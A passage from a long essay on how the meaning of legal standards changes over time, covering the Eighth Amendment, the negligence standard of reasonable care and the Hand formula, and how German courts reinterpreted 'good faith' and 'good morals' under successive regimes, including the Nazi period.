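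This last step is the doubtful one, because cruelty can't be analysed in a laboratory. *The Rules of "Goodness"* (Bloomfield, 2003) quotes a substitute proposed by Richard Boyd, a Cornell realist. On Boyd's account, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include people recognising the easy cases, passing on roughly correct beliefs and deferring to experts. "Good" would refer to whatever property has regulated its use in this way, and moral philosophers could discover that property.

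Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons constructed Moral Twin Earth as a counterexample to the view that "good" simply refers to whatever property regulates its use. It adapts an older thought experiment about a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which the inhabitants call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. Most people conclude that the word has a different meaning there and that nobody has made a mistake. Now suppose that the property regulating the use of "good" is roughly the maximisation of happiness on Earth, but acting from duty on Moral Twin Earth. If "good" worked like "water", the two populations would mean different things by the word and would have nothing to argue about. But most people think they would be disagreeing about what is good.

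Bloomfield accepts that this defeats the Cornell realists, and proposes "healthy" as a better model than "water". It can be a fact that a diet is healthy for a cat and also a fact that it is unhealthy for a person. If two populations call different things good, either some relevant difference between them makes both right, or at least one of them is wrong. Brink replied that speakers' intentions also help determine what a moral word refers to, so if people on both planets mean to pick out whatever justifies their conduct to one another, they are talking about the same thing and can disagree about it. Janice Dowell instead challenged the evidence, arguing that speaking English well gives nobody special insight into what a word means in the language of an imaginary planet.

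Lawyers face a version of the Twin Earth problem when they compare past and present uses of a word. Perhaps the use of "cruel" was regulated in 1791 by pain beyond what custom allowed, and is regulated now by treatment that degrades a person. On Boyd's account, the word may then refer to something different, just as "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. A court that struck down an old punishment as degrading would be applying a new word with the old spelling. On Bloomfield's or Brink's account, the court might instead be correcting the drafters' mistake about cruelty. None of these accounts gives a court a test for whether it has learned more about cruelty or only changed its mind. Solum raises a related practical problem: even if such properties exist, judges may be unable to track them and may fall back on their ideology.

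The semantic argument therefore shows only how a reading that the drafters would have rejected could be faithful to their words. A given reading is faithful in this way only if the interpreter is right about the value, so people who disagree about the value will disagree about the reading too.

### The pillory

The Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" dates from 1791. Suppose a state now brings back the pillory, a wooden frame that held offenders by the head and hands while a crowd abused them.

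The drafters' expectations about how the Eighth Amendment would apply support the state's use of the pillory. The Congress that proposed the amendment also passed a crimes act in 1790 that prescribed an hour in the pillory for perjury, so its members evidently did not think they were abolishing that punishment.

The drafters' purpose could favour either side, because they did not say how broadly to describe it. If they aimed to stop officials from inventing new torments, the pillory, an old and familiar punishment, does not conflict with that aim. If they aimed to prevent needless suffering, a court would ask whether a fine would work as well, and the state would probably lose.

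A court that asks what cruelty is, as best understood, gives no special weight to the drafters' opinion about which punishments are cruel. Dworkin made the same point about the death penalty, which was "standard and unquestioned" when the clause was adopted. Judges today disagree about the death penalty, but most would probably find the pillory cruel and rule against a state that used it.

The drafters' method affects how a court reads the word "unusual". The legal historian John Stinneford argues that it was a term of art for practices "contrary to long usage". A lawyer of 1791 would have been trained to look for such technical senses, while a modern reader might take the word to mean merely "rare". But a court must also know when to measure long usage. In 2015 Solum reconstructed Stinneford's reading as referring to usage at the time of ratification, which would seem to leave the pillory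 permanently lawful. In 2023 Solum wrote that the pillory would be unusual today and, if cruel, forbidden. He offered the earlier version only as an illustration. Still, the same historical definition supports opposite results, depending on a date that the amendment does not specify.

Even if later interpreters fully share the drafters' method, the meaning may change over time. Stephen Sachs, another originalist, points out that if the founders' own rules of interpretation had required courts to update the law with every change in language, the original meaning would contribute little today.

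### Three sources of change

When a court forbids what an earlier court allowed, the facts may have changed, the court's view of the value may have changed, or different people may be deciding.

*New facts* cause the least trouble. Revolvers did not exist in 1791, so nobody then had any expectations about them. But if "arms" meant weapons that an individual can carry, as Solum supposes, then revolvers are arms. The ladder clip is another new fact. Some facts are new only to the interpreters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a person whom everyone at the founding wrongly believed to be foreign-born and therefore ineligible for the presidency. That person was eligible all along, and discovering the true birthplace does not change the law.

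*A revised view of the value* is harder to assess. People in 1791 could see what the pillory did to a person, so later generations differ from them mainly in what they think of it. *Changing Against the Times* (2020) recounts how the Supreme Court accepted this kind of change in *Weems v. United States* (1910), stating that the clause "may acquire meaning as public opinion becomes enlightened". But public opinion may become harsher instead of more enlightened, and a court that followed it would then allow more cruelty under the same words. Dworkin thought it was a mistake to defend such rulings by saying that ideas of cruelty change, because that suggests the court is altering what the Constitution enacted. He wanted judges to decide for themselves what is cruel, whatever the public thought.

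A reading can change because the interpreters change, even if nobody has learned anything or been persuaded. Solum imagines nine judges split four, three and two among three conceptions of the same value. A couple of retirements could give a different conception the most support. The politicians who fill the vacancies usually know what the candidates believe.

In principle, we could find out why a later court rules differently by keeping the earlier judges in office. If they agreed with the later court after learning the new facts, the facts would explain the change. If they agreed only after hearing a moral argument, the change would reflect a revised view of the value, as when a child convinces Dworkin's father. If neither changed their minds, the difference would come from replacing them. Nobody can try this on the judges of 1791, but an AI developer who has kept an older model could give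 it new facts and arguments and compare its rulings with its successor's.

For courts, we mostly have written opinions, which are poor evidence on this question. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), a plurality of the Supreme Court declined to apply "evolving standards of decency" to challenges to methods of execution. We cannot tell from its opinion whether other judges would have found its reasons convincing. Judges almost never cite the court's membership as a reason for a ruling, and judges who serve a new regime can present its wishes as what the old words require, as German judges did with "good faith" after 1933.

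## How have courts filled in “reasonable care”?

English and American judges, not legislatures, developed the general duty of reasonable care case by case. Each court looked for guidance to earlier judges rather than to a drafter. Three well-known decisions, one about a haystack, one about two tugs and one about a barge, each added something to the standard.

### The haystack

In 1835 an English farmer named Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to two cottages owned by Vaughan. Over the next five weeks people repeatedly warned him that the stack might catch fire. Menlove had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the stack down he said "he would chance it". He did cut a sort of chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack heated up and burst into flames, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

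The trial judge in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) told the jury that Menlove had to use the reasonable caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he could not help lacking "the highest order of intelligence". They also complained that nobody could say what a prudent man would do, and said that courts had recently replaced the prudent man standard with a test of honesty in the law on bills of exchange (written orders to pay money).

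Chief Justice Tindal thought Menlove's own test was the uncertain one, because people's judgment varies endlessly and a duty that depended on each defendant's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". Juries, he said, had always managed to apply the prudent-man test. The court refused Menlove a new trial. Under its ruling, a person who owes reasonable care does not get to define it, however sincere he is. Vague contract terms are hard to exploit for a similar reason.

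The judges denied that they were making new law. Tindal accepted that no court had decided such a case before, but he took the prudent man standard from cases about borrowed goods. Justice Park relied on an old case about a fire that had spread from one field to another. One judge in that case had objected that farmers usually burned their stubble, but his colleagues outvoted him. Legal theorists often trace the "reasonable man" to the case about Menlove's haystack, though Simon Stern has found a precursor in a criminal case of 1703, as Tobia notes in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018).

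### The tugs without radios

Custom is an obvious guide to what reasonable care requires, because a careful person usually does what others in the same trade do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained why custom cannot be the only guide.

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost the last of its three barges. A station in Arlington had broadcast a forecast of "fresh to strong" winds on the evening before the gale, but neither tug received it. The company supplied no radios, and the masters' own were out of order. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater that afternoon, after a milder forecast. The master of the *Montrose* said he would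 have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast.

Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios. Hand agreed that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but he refused to let the trade set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. By then a reliable set cost little and greatly protected a tug that could not easily turn back with half a mile of barges behind it. The barges had also been leaky, and the court held the tugs partly responsible.

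Hand could have decided the case on a narrower ground. The trade had no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, and he said that in such a case a court could side with the more careful owners. For the broader principle, he cited earlier decisions, including two Supreme Court cases about railways, while admitting that his own court had sometimes treated trade practice as the standard. He was choosing between two existing lines of authority. The new element was the radio, which a court applying the same standard a few decades earlier could not have required.

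### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand tried to say in general terms when a person has to take a precaution. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York Harbor carelessly checked the lines of six moored barges, which then broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat. The Second Circuit had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless and should bear part of the loss.

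Hand went through more than a dozen decisions on absent bargees, the oldest from 1843, and found no general rule. A century of precedent had not turned this part of the standard into a rule in the way Kaplow's account would lead us to expect. Hand thought the reason was that the answer depends on three things that vary from case to case: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

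B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into this formula. He wrote that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the risk, but that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Because barges were constantly on the move in wartime, he held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the man had a good excuse. This bargee had made up his excuse, so the owner recovered only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking. Hand left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that custom might settle that.

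Suppose a roofer who leans a ladder against a gutter has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs 30,000, and a clip would remove the risk entirely. The expected loss is 0.01 × 30,000 = 300, so under the formula he is negligent to go without the clip if it costs 200, but not if it costs 400. Most clips would not remove the whole risk, so later writers usually treat P as the *increase* in the chance of harm from leaving out the precaution. A clip that only halves the risk saves 150 on average, so the roofer need not pay 200 for it.

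| What has changed | B | P | L | P × L | Negligent to go without the clip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400 | 1% | 30,000 | 300 | No |
| The clip becomes cheaper | 200 | 1% | 30,000 | 300 | Yes |
| New evidence shows that ladders slip more often | 400 | 2% | 30,000 | 600 | Yes |
| The court begins to count pain as a loss | 400 | 1% | 50,000 | 500 | Yes |

When the price falls from 400 to 200, the verdict changes under the same standard. New evidence about accidents has the same effect. But if the court begins to count pain, it has changed its mind about what matters, while the ladder, the clip and the injury are the same as before. The formula cannot show which kind of change has happened, because it leaves open what to include in B and L. Hand himself counted the bargee's freedom to go ashore in B, along with the owner's expenses, but never said what it was worth.

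### Does the formula explain the standard or replace it?

The formula became central to American teaching on negligence. In 2010 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential restatements of the law, named the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in judging reasonable care. Supporters such as William Landes and Richard Posner argue that people weigh costs against benefits intuitively, which would mean that Hand's formula describes what juries were already doing.

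Courts occasionally have real figures. Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, describes a company that sued its bank for failing to catch forged cheques. The bank checked only a small random sample of signatures. Checking them all would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few, if any, additional forgeries, so the court ruled for the bank.

Such figures are rare, and Hand acknowledged that courts often cannot get them. American judges also leave most decisions about reasonable care to juries and give them little guidance beyond the phrase itself. Steven Hetcher, a critic of Hand's formula, concluded that it had played almost no part in countless jury verdicts.

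Other critics object that the formula adds up everyone's costs and benefits without regard to who bears them. A company may therefore impose a serious risk on a stranger if avoiding the risk would cost the company slightly more than the stranger stands to lose. Legal theorists who follow Immanuel Kant reply that nobody may expose others to a significant risk without their consent merely because it is cheaper. English judges came close to this view in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman on a quiet road. The club won because the chance of such an accident was so small, but Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought it would be wrong to consider how difficult it would have been to prevent. In his view, a club that could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. A 1967 decision gave cost some role where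 a risk is real but small. In a study of nineteenth-century negligence opinions from New Hampshire and California, Gary Schwartz found no case where the money saved was enough to excuse a missing precaution.

Jaeger tested the rival accounts on 1,046 Americans in five experiments. In the first, a farmer chose the cheaper of two farming methods, and a landslide destroyed a neighbour's barn. The safer method would have cost the farmer $6 or $100,000 more. The chance of a landslide was 0.2 or 20 per cent, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. The expected loss ran from $8 to $80,000, so the safer method was always worth its cost at $6 and never at $100,000. Only that cost should have affected the answers under the Hand formula.

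Participants did judge Dylan more harshly when the safer method was cheap. They also did so when a landslide was more likely, whatever the cost of preventing it, but the value of the barn made no significant difference. Across the five experiments, participants gave the risk, especially its probability, more weight than it has in the formula, even when Jaeger told them the recommendation from a cost-benefit analysis.

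Custom may matter more than either. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) gave 210 people cases that included Hand's three quantities and the percentage of people who would have taken the missing precaution. The percentage influenced their judgments, but the cost-benefit comparison did not. Tobia and colleagues suggest in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025) that the wording of the jury instructions might have contributed to this result, but Jaeger thinks that explanation is unlikely.

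The participants in these studies read short written cases alone and did not deliberate as a jury. Even so, the formula seems to describe part of how people apply "reasonable care" but miss a good deal of it. A judge who ordered jurors to apply only the formula would replace the standard with a narrower one.

### Between the average and the ideal

Ordinary people may not simply compare costs. Tobia's experiments suggest that they consider both what most people do and what people ought to do. In the experiment closest to legal practice, 217 people considered thirteen quantities, such as the length of a defendant's wait for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average for each quantity, another the ideal, and a third what was reasonable. A fourth group also judged what was reasonable, but imagined being jurors.

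| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Reasonable, as a juror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighbourhood | 29.9 | 10.5 | 16.1 | 13.2 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety | 12.8 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 18.5 |

For eleven of the thirteen quantities, the imagined jurors' figure fell between the average and the ideal. The same was true of eleven quantities in the group without the jury setting, although that group's figure for car safety was well above the ideal. Two smaller experiments, with 48 and 59 people, used everyday quantities such as hours of television and found the same pattern in 17 and 18 of 20 cases.

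The answers to one of those everyday questions show why we should not take the results as a guide to what the law requires. Participants who imagined themselves on a jury put the legally reasonable amount to cheat on one's taxes at $247, between an average of $605 and an "ideal" of $136, although the law allows no cheating at all. They may have been influenced by what they believed others get away with, or may have felt obliged to give a number. In a later review, *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) still concludes that the evidence favours a mixture of the usual and the desirable over intuitive cost-benefit analysis.

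If this is right, the standard of reasonable care can rise or fall without anyone changing their ideals. Suppose roofers gradually stop tying their ladders. Jurors who know this will tend to expect less of the next roofer, even if they still think every ladder should be tied. Hand tried to prevent this by denying the trade the power to set its own test, but jurors do not have to explain how much weight they gave common practice.

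### Whose custom?

American law treats doctors differently from tug owners. Frakes and Jena point out that malpractice law largely holds doctors to the customs of their own profession, so custom sets the standard of care and is not just evidence of it. Courts still have to decide which doctors' customs count.

Under the traditional "locality rule", a doctor had to follow the practices of local doctors. Frakes explains in an appendix to his main study of the rule that the patient also had to rely on local doctors to prove what those practices were, and they might not want to testify against a colleague. Over time many states replaced this rule with a national standard.

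Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used these changes to test whether the choice of benchmark affects what doctors do. He estimated that, for various treatments and diagnostic procedures, the gap between a state's rate of use and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 per cent once the state adopted the national standard. For example, if a state's doctors had performed an operation on 30 patients in every thousand, against 20 nationally, the state's rate would fall to between 25 and 27. A state that started at 10 would rise to between 13 and 15. The new benchmark therefore did not simply lead doctors to do more, as a demand for greater caution might have.

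*Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, by Frakes and colleagues (2015), found a similar convergence in surgery rates across counties, with larger effects in rural ones. Frakes describes the 2013 result as an association, and states may have switched standards partly because their doctors were already becoming more like doctors elsewhere. But the size of the change suggests that what "reasonable care" requires in practice can depend largely on whose behaviour a court compares with the defendant's.

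This benchmark is also partly circular. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits do what other doctors do, and courts then treat that common practice as the standard of care. If the whole profession adopts an unnecessary test, a doctor who leaves it out may look careless. Under Hand's approach to the tugs, a court could find the whole profession's practice inadequate, but judges, who know less about medicine than doctors do, would then have to decide what good medicine requires.

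### New facts and new content

The cheap radio is the clearest new fact in these cases. Tindal could have ruled against the tugs in 1932 without changing his view of prudence, if he had known what a receiver did and what it cost.

Menlove's case was different, because nobody disputed the warnings or the fire. The two sides disagreed about whether to judge Menlove by his own best judgment or by that of a prudent man. His lawyers argued that English courts had recently adopted the first kind of standard in cases on bills of exchange. Tindal described his ruling as the old rule applied to a new case. But by extending the prudent man standard to a farmer's use of his own land, the court also decided part of what the duty required.

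Whether the Hand formula added content to "reasonable care" depends on how later courts use it. Hand's own ruling on the *Anna C* relied on factors that earlier judges had weighed, such as storms and crowded harbours. A court that treats the formula as the whole test does add content, because it excludes the question of who bears the risk. Such a court could agree with Lord Reid on the height of the fence, the chance of a ball reaching the road and the price of a taller fence, and still disagree with him about whether the price matters, so no new fact could settle their disagreement.

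The switch from local to national medical custom probably involved both kinds of change. A rural doctor's access to the same journals as a specialist in Boston is a new fact, and it leaves the doctor less excuse for not knowing what is in them. But a state that adopts the national standard also compares the doctor with a different group.

It is hard to call any of these changes unfaithful, because there was no original drafter whose aims we could check them against. We can ask whether the judges kept to their predecessors' method, and in all three cases they did, by reasoning from earlier decisions. But this test is weak, because Hand would have passed it just as easily by following the decisions that treated trade custom as the standard.

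American juries decide much of what "reasonable care" means, and unlike judges, they usually don't explain their decisions. If jurors today expect more care than jurors did a century ago, we cannot tell from their verdicts how much of the change comes from cheaper precautions and how much from a different idea of what people owe to strangers.

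## What happened to “good faith” in Germany under five political systems?

The German Civil Code offers clearer evidence than "reasonable care", which nobody enacted and which jurors came to see differently too gradually for us to date the changes. A legislature passed the Code, it took effect in 1900, and two of its broadest provisions kept their wording while Germany went from an empire to a republic, then a dictatorship, then two rival states. Section 242 obliges a debtor to perform as good faith requires, with regard to common practice. Section 138 voids any transaction that offends good morals. Lawyers call broad standards in a code *general clauses*.

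This is close to a natural experiment, because if courts read the same words differently under different governments, the words cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because wars, inflation and new statutes also changed German law, and East Germany replaced the code with its own in 1976.

### What the drafters feared

The drafters said in 1888 that section 138 gave judges a degree of discretion unknown in large areas of the law, and that mistakes were possible. They trusted the conscientiousness of German judges to limit the damage. In *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung*, a study of how courts used sections 138 and 242 under the Nazis, Anstötz (2023) doubts that so much discretion was new.

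The drafters were more cautious about fairness between debtor and creditor. Lawyers had inherited from Roman law a defence that let a judge reject a valid claim because enforcing it would be unfair. Two of the commissions that worked on the code refused to include this defence in a general form. Haferkamp (1997) reports in *Bemerkungen zur deutschen Privatrechtswissenschaft zwischen 1925 und 1935* that they feared the judge's subjective feeling would replace a fixed rule. Yet the draft that became section 242 already contained a similar defence for debts, and Haferkamp regards the result as a compromise.

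In 1901 the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, tried to keep judges' private opinions out of section 138 by holding that good morals meant the sense of decency of all people who think fairly and justly. Judges who applied this test had to look to other people's views, but they also had to decide which people think fairly. A government that claimed to speak for the whole nation could offer to decide that for them.

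### The mortgage

Inflation was the first major test of section 242. The Reichsgericht's *RGZ 107, 78* (1923) concerned land at Lüderitzbucht, in the former German South-West Africa, now Namibia. A lender had held a 13,000-mark mortgage on the land since 1913. The debt fell due on 1 April 1920, and the landowner transferred 18,980 paper marks to cover the loan and overdue interest. He then asked the lender to hand over the mortgage document and agree to have the entry removed from the land register.

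The lender refused. He wanted the hard currency that had once circulated in the colony, or its value. He said it would be "pure mockery" if landowners could pay off their creditors in nearly worthless paper and keep the increased value of the land. The cost of living had risen tenfold by 1920, so 18,980 marks bought roughly what 1,900 had bought before the inflation. Two Berlin courts nevertheless ruled for the landowner.

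The Reichsgericht reversed their rulings on 28 November 1923, by which time the paper mark had lost practically all its value. The landowner's best argument was a 1909 currency law that made the central bank's notes legal tender, so creditors had to accept them at face value. The court replied that the legislature had assumed the notes would stay as good as hard money and had not considered a severe depreciation, let alone a collapse. Once the collapse came, the currency law conflicted with section 242, and the court held that section 242 must prevail.

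Section 157 of the code offered a second route to the same result. It tells courts to interpret contracts as good faith requires, so a judge could ask what lender and borrower would have agreed if they had foreseen the inflation. This has the same form as Yudkowsky's question about what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The judge's question is fairly easy to answer, because a lender in 1913 would hardly have agreed to accept repayment of a tenth of the loan's value.

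The court said that not every mortgage creditor could demand more money, and that those who could would not all receive the same proportion. It set no rate, and judges had to weigh the rise in the value of the land, the debtor's economic strength, whether the land was agricultural, industrial or urban, the taxes on it, and any rent lost through laws protecting tenants. The appeal court then had to decide whether the mark had already fallen far enough by the spring of 1920. If it had not, the lender had been wrong to refuse the money, and the appeal court had to consider whether his refusal had lost him any claim based on the later collapse.

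The landowner also pointed out that lawyers in 1920 had not generally accepted such adjustments. The Reichsgericht considered this irrelevant, since "incorrect legal notions in the year 1920 can no longer be decisive today". On this view, section 242 had covered the case all along, just as the father's instruction to be fair in Dworkin's example had always required what his child only later understood.

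The judges had reached this position in stages. In an earlier dispute over the price of steam, the Reichsgericht had agreed that a customer who insisted on the contract price was not offending good morals, but had still allowed the supplier to ask for more because circumstances had changed. The mortgage ruling extended such adjustments from contracts for the exchange of goods or services to loans.

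### Was the ruling faithful?

Judged by the text of the currency law, the ruling was unfaithful. The law made banknotes legal tender and contained no exception for inflation.

The ruling is easier to defend if it is judged by the purpose of the legal-tender law. According to the court, the legislature treated payment in notes as payment of the same value because, in normal conditions, it was. A law passed on that assumption gives little guidance about a mark that has lost nearly all its value. But people will accept paper worth as much as gold without a law requiring it. A legal-tender law matters most when creditors would rather have something else, so its drafters may have meant creditors to bear at least part of the risk that the notes would lose value.

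The argument from lack of foresight is also much stronger for 1909 than for 1923. By 1923 the legislature had lived through years of inflation and passed several measures adjusting particular kinds of debt. The Reichsgericht took these as proof that the legislature had given up the principle that a mark equals a mark. One could just as well conclude that the legislature had chosen its exceptions and wanted the principle to apply everywhere else.

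The drafters of the Civil Code had refused to give judges a general power to set aside valid claims on grounds of fairness, yet the court was now using section 242 to set aside part of a statute. Two historians quoted by Hughes (1983), in *Private Equity, Social Inequity*, judge the ruling harshly. David Southern calls it "judicial rebellion against the law", and John Dawson calls the court's reference to legislative intent a "passing salute". Hughes argues that between 1914 and 1924 German judges made their own idea of equity, rather than statutes, the final guarantee of justice. Southern also mentions that judges were creditors, and that some contemporaries accused them of using the issue to gain power over parliament.

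Haferkamp (2016), in *On the German History of Method in Civil Law in Five Systems*, sees less of a break. Courts had already used good faith before the First World War to get around binding rules in hard cases, and he thinks it remained a kind of relief valve as long as nobody attached a definite political programme to it. The ruling is much easier to defend as faithful to what nearly everyone had assumed about money before the war than as obedience to the legislature of 1923.

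### The judges' letter

In 1924 the association of judges at the Reichsgericht went further. It wrote to the government that good faith stood above any single statute, and that the legislature "may not, by word of command, circumvent" a result that good faith required. If courts had acted on this claim, the legislature could not have corrected their reading of section 242 by statute.

Contemporaries thought the letter outrageous, and it had no practical effect. Haferkamp recounts that the court's combined civil divisions and its president, Walter Simons, made clear they would not place themselves above the legislature. According to a note by Hughes, several Reichsgericht judges apparently wrote later that they had never agreed with the letter.

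Meanwhile, the government had issued a decree allowing most mortgage creditors 15 per cent of the original gold value. In 1925 two statutes replaced the decree and raised the rate for mortgages to 25 per cent, or 3,250 gold marks on a loan of 13,000. A fixed percentage replaced the inquiry into each debtor's land, rents and taxes. Kaplow's model predicts this, because a rule becomes worth writing when the same question arises in many cases.

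### Redirecting the clauses

Justus Wilhelm Hedemann, a law professor, finished a book in 1932 that warned of a "flight into the general clauses". He had seen in Soviet Russia how a ruling class could write very broad clauses and then decide alone what they meant. He wrote that a general clause remains a standard, however elastic, when independent judges apply it, but becomes a weapon when the supreme power in the state uses it for its own conduct. *Doložky veřejného blaha a neurčité právní pojmy v nacistickém smluvním právu* (Tauchen, 2011), a Czech study of Nazi contract law, quotes the passage at length.

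The book appeared in 1933, and many Nazi lawyers wanted to do what it warned against. Hedemann soon came to agree with them and later led the work on a Nazi replacement for the Civil Code.

Carl Schmitt, the best-known legal theorist to serve the new regime, wrote that once "good faith" refers to the interest of the people as a whole instead of a society of individuals, "the entire legal system is altered" without anyone having to amend a single section. In guidelines for legal practice published in 1933, he said that the principles of the Nazi movement must determine what good faith and good morals require. He also claimed that this left judges as tightly bound as before. That was true in the sense that judges still had to apply a standard other than their own consciences, but they now had to look to the party for it instead of to people who think fairly and justly.

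This is the clearest form of *capture*, a change in interpretation caused by a group or regime that steers the interpreters to its own ends. Interest groups can do this too, usually more slowly. The new government forced Jewish judges off the bench in 1933, but most of their colleagues stayed, so it did not have to replace the whole judiciary.

Karl Larenz, another law professor, answered Hedemann's warning by saying that judges could now rely on the shared convictions of a united people. Before 1933, any judge who took a firm position would have offended part of the nation. But a regime that imprisons its opponents can produce the appearance of agreement. Hans Frank, who led the Nazi lawyers' organisation, made the real source of authority plainer in 1936, when he told lawyers to ask themselves at every decision how Hitler would decide in their place.

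Some Nazi scholars wanted to define good morals by statute, for example by voiding any transaction that obviously harmed the common welfare. Tauchen reports that such definitions were not especially welcome, because judges were supposed to apply an open clause tied to Nazi ideology rather than a precise text.

The standard account of the whole process is Bernd Rüthers's *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation"), first published in 1968 (Rüthers 2022). Rüthers argues that lawyers transformed private law under the Nazis largely by reinterpreting old provisions. The usual methods of interpretation did little to stop them. As Anstötz summarises the argument, judges who asked what the legislature had wanted reached the same results as judges who asked what the text objectively meant, because both cared more about renewing the law than about keeping to a method.

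Nazi writers also treated old and new laws differently. Most thought that a judge should reinterpret a pre-1933 statute if it conflicted with Nazi ideology, and refuse to apply it if reinterpretation failed. A judge had no such freedom with the regime's own statutes. Someone who read only one judgment might have thought its author believed in strict obedience to statutes, or in very free interpretation, depending on the date of the statute.

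### What the courts did

Some courts acted quickly. In July 1933 a man named Günther adopted Manasse, a baptised Protestant and war veteran who wanted a German-sounding name. In September a regional court in Berlin held the adoption contract void under section 138. It reasoned that the contract concealed Manasse's "non-Aryan" descent, while the new state wanted to reveal people's descent and separate the races. Hitler had been in office for less than eight months, and the court did not rely on any racial statute.

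In 1935 a Hamburg appeal court used section 138, the code's "good morals" provision, against a Jewish merchant who had bought a mail-order coffee business together with its seller's name. The seller had promised not to compete and later wanted to escape the promise. The court held the agreement to continue the name void because customers might not realise that the owner was Jewish. Nobody who knew the code in 1900 could have predicted from the words "good morals" that a seller could get out of a sale this way.

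Other cases are harder to interpret. In 1935 the Reichsgericht allowed a company to cut a widow's pension under section 242, although the two sides had already agreed on a reduction in 1932. It said that ideas about good faith change, and that people who had received especially high pay could now be expected to sacrifice more for the nation's economy. Twelve years earlier the same clause had protected a lender from losing the value of a fixed claim. Anstötz sees the Nazi idea of community behind the pension ruling, and the court's language supports this. But the republic had already dealt with high pensions in an emergency decree of 1931, and a court with no Nazi sympathies might also have approved a further cut in a depression.

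Courts could use ideological language even in ordinary decisions. A court in Gera invoked the party slogan that the common good comes before self-interest in ruling that an electricity company's customers had to tolerate power lines across their land. It added that good faith allowed the company to build only what it needed. Many democratic countries have similar rules about power lines.

Some courts refused to follow the new ideology. In 1882 a Bavarian municipality had promised the local parish that it would supplement the priest's salary. After 1933 the municipality argued that the National Socialist revolution had released it from the contract, which it had made under completely different political conditions. The Bavarian administrative court rejected this argument in 1936. It held that keeping contracts was a moral demand that no legal order could abandon, and that changed circumstances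 could excuse a party only in very exceptional cases. Tauchen takes the case from *The Dual State*, in which Ernst Fraenkel argued that ordinary law went on operating in Nazi Germany beside a second sphere of unrestrained political power.

The same year, a local court in Wanne-Eickel dismissed the claim of a storm trooper who did not want to pay a Jewish firm for goods he had bought. When a supplier excused a missed delivery by saying he had put a foreign order first to earn scarce foreign currency for the nation, the Reichsgericht answered that he had been pursuing his own profit.

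These rulings show that judges still had some choice, at least in the mid-1930s. The Bavarian case involved a town and a parish and raised no racial question, yet even there the court defended contracts partly as a foundation of the "national community". Anstötz selected cases to illustrate the influence of Nazi ideas. We cannot determine from either set how often judges used the choice they had, or what proportion of decisions changed.

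Professors' writings cannot replace such a count. Haferkamp warns against inferring how judges decided individual cases from the methods that academics recommended. Judges sometimes followed a text strictly, sometimes interpreted it freely, and sometimes decided "just so". Schmitt's essays are good evidence of what the regime's lawyers wanted from the general clauses, but judgments are needed to establish how far the courts went along.

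### After 1945

The next inflation revived the argument about money. In 1946 and 1947 courts in Kiel, Bonn and Kleve relied on good faith to excuse creditors from accepting payment at face value. The British military government then prohibited revaluation and barred courts from using section 242, among other provisions, to evade the ban. The president of a regional court in Aschaffenburg objected that section 242 was "more than positive law" and that nobody could exclude it. He was in substance repeating the judges' letter of 1924. The idea of a law above legislation had more appeal after twelve years of Nazi statutes.

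Some Nazi-era readings also survived. In the 1940 edition of a leading commentary on the code, the section on good faith stated that every right contains a duty and is limited by the values of the "national community". Haferkamp shows that the 1951 edition replaced the national community with "general moral principles" and kept the doctrine, on the ground that the idea behind it had merit. A later editor removed the remaining political traces in 1969. The doctrine may be sound, but lawyers who learned it from the later editions could not tell from the text that it had a political origin.

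East Germany's rulers had less use for theories of interpretation, and little need to redefine good faith, because they controlled judges directly. They wanted the politically desired decision, whatever method the judges used to justify it. By the late 1950s legal scholars had largely stopped trying to bind judges to the state through a method of interpretation, though the lower courts remained somewhat less political than the supreme court.

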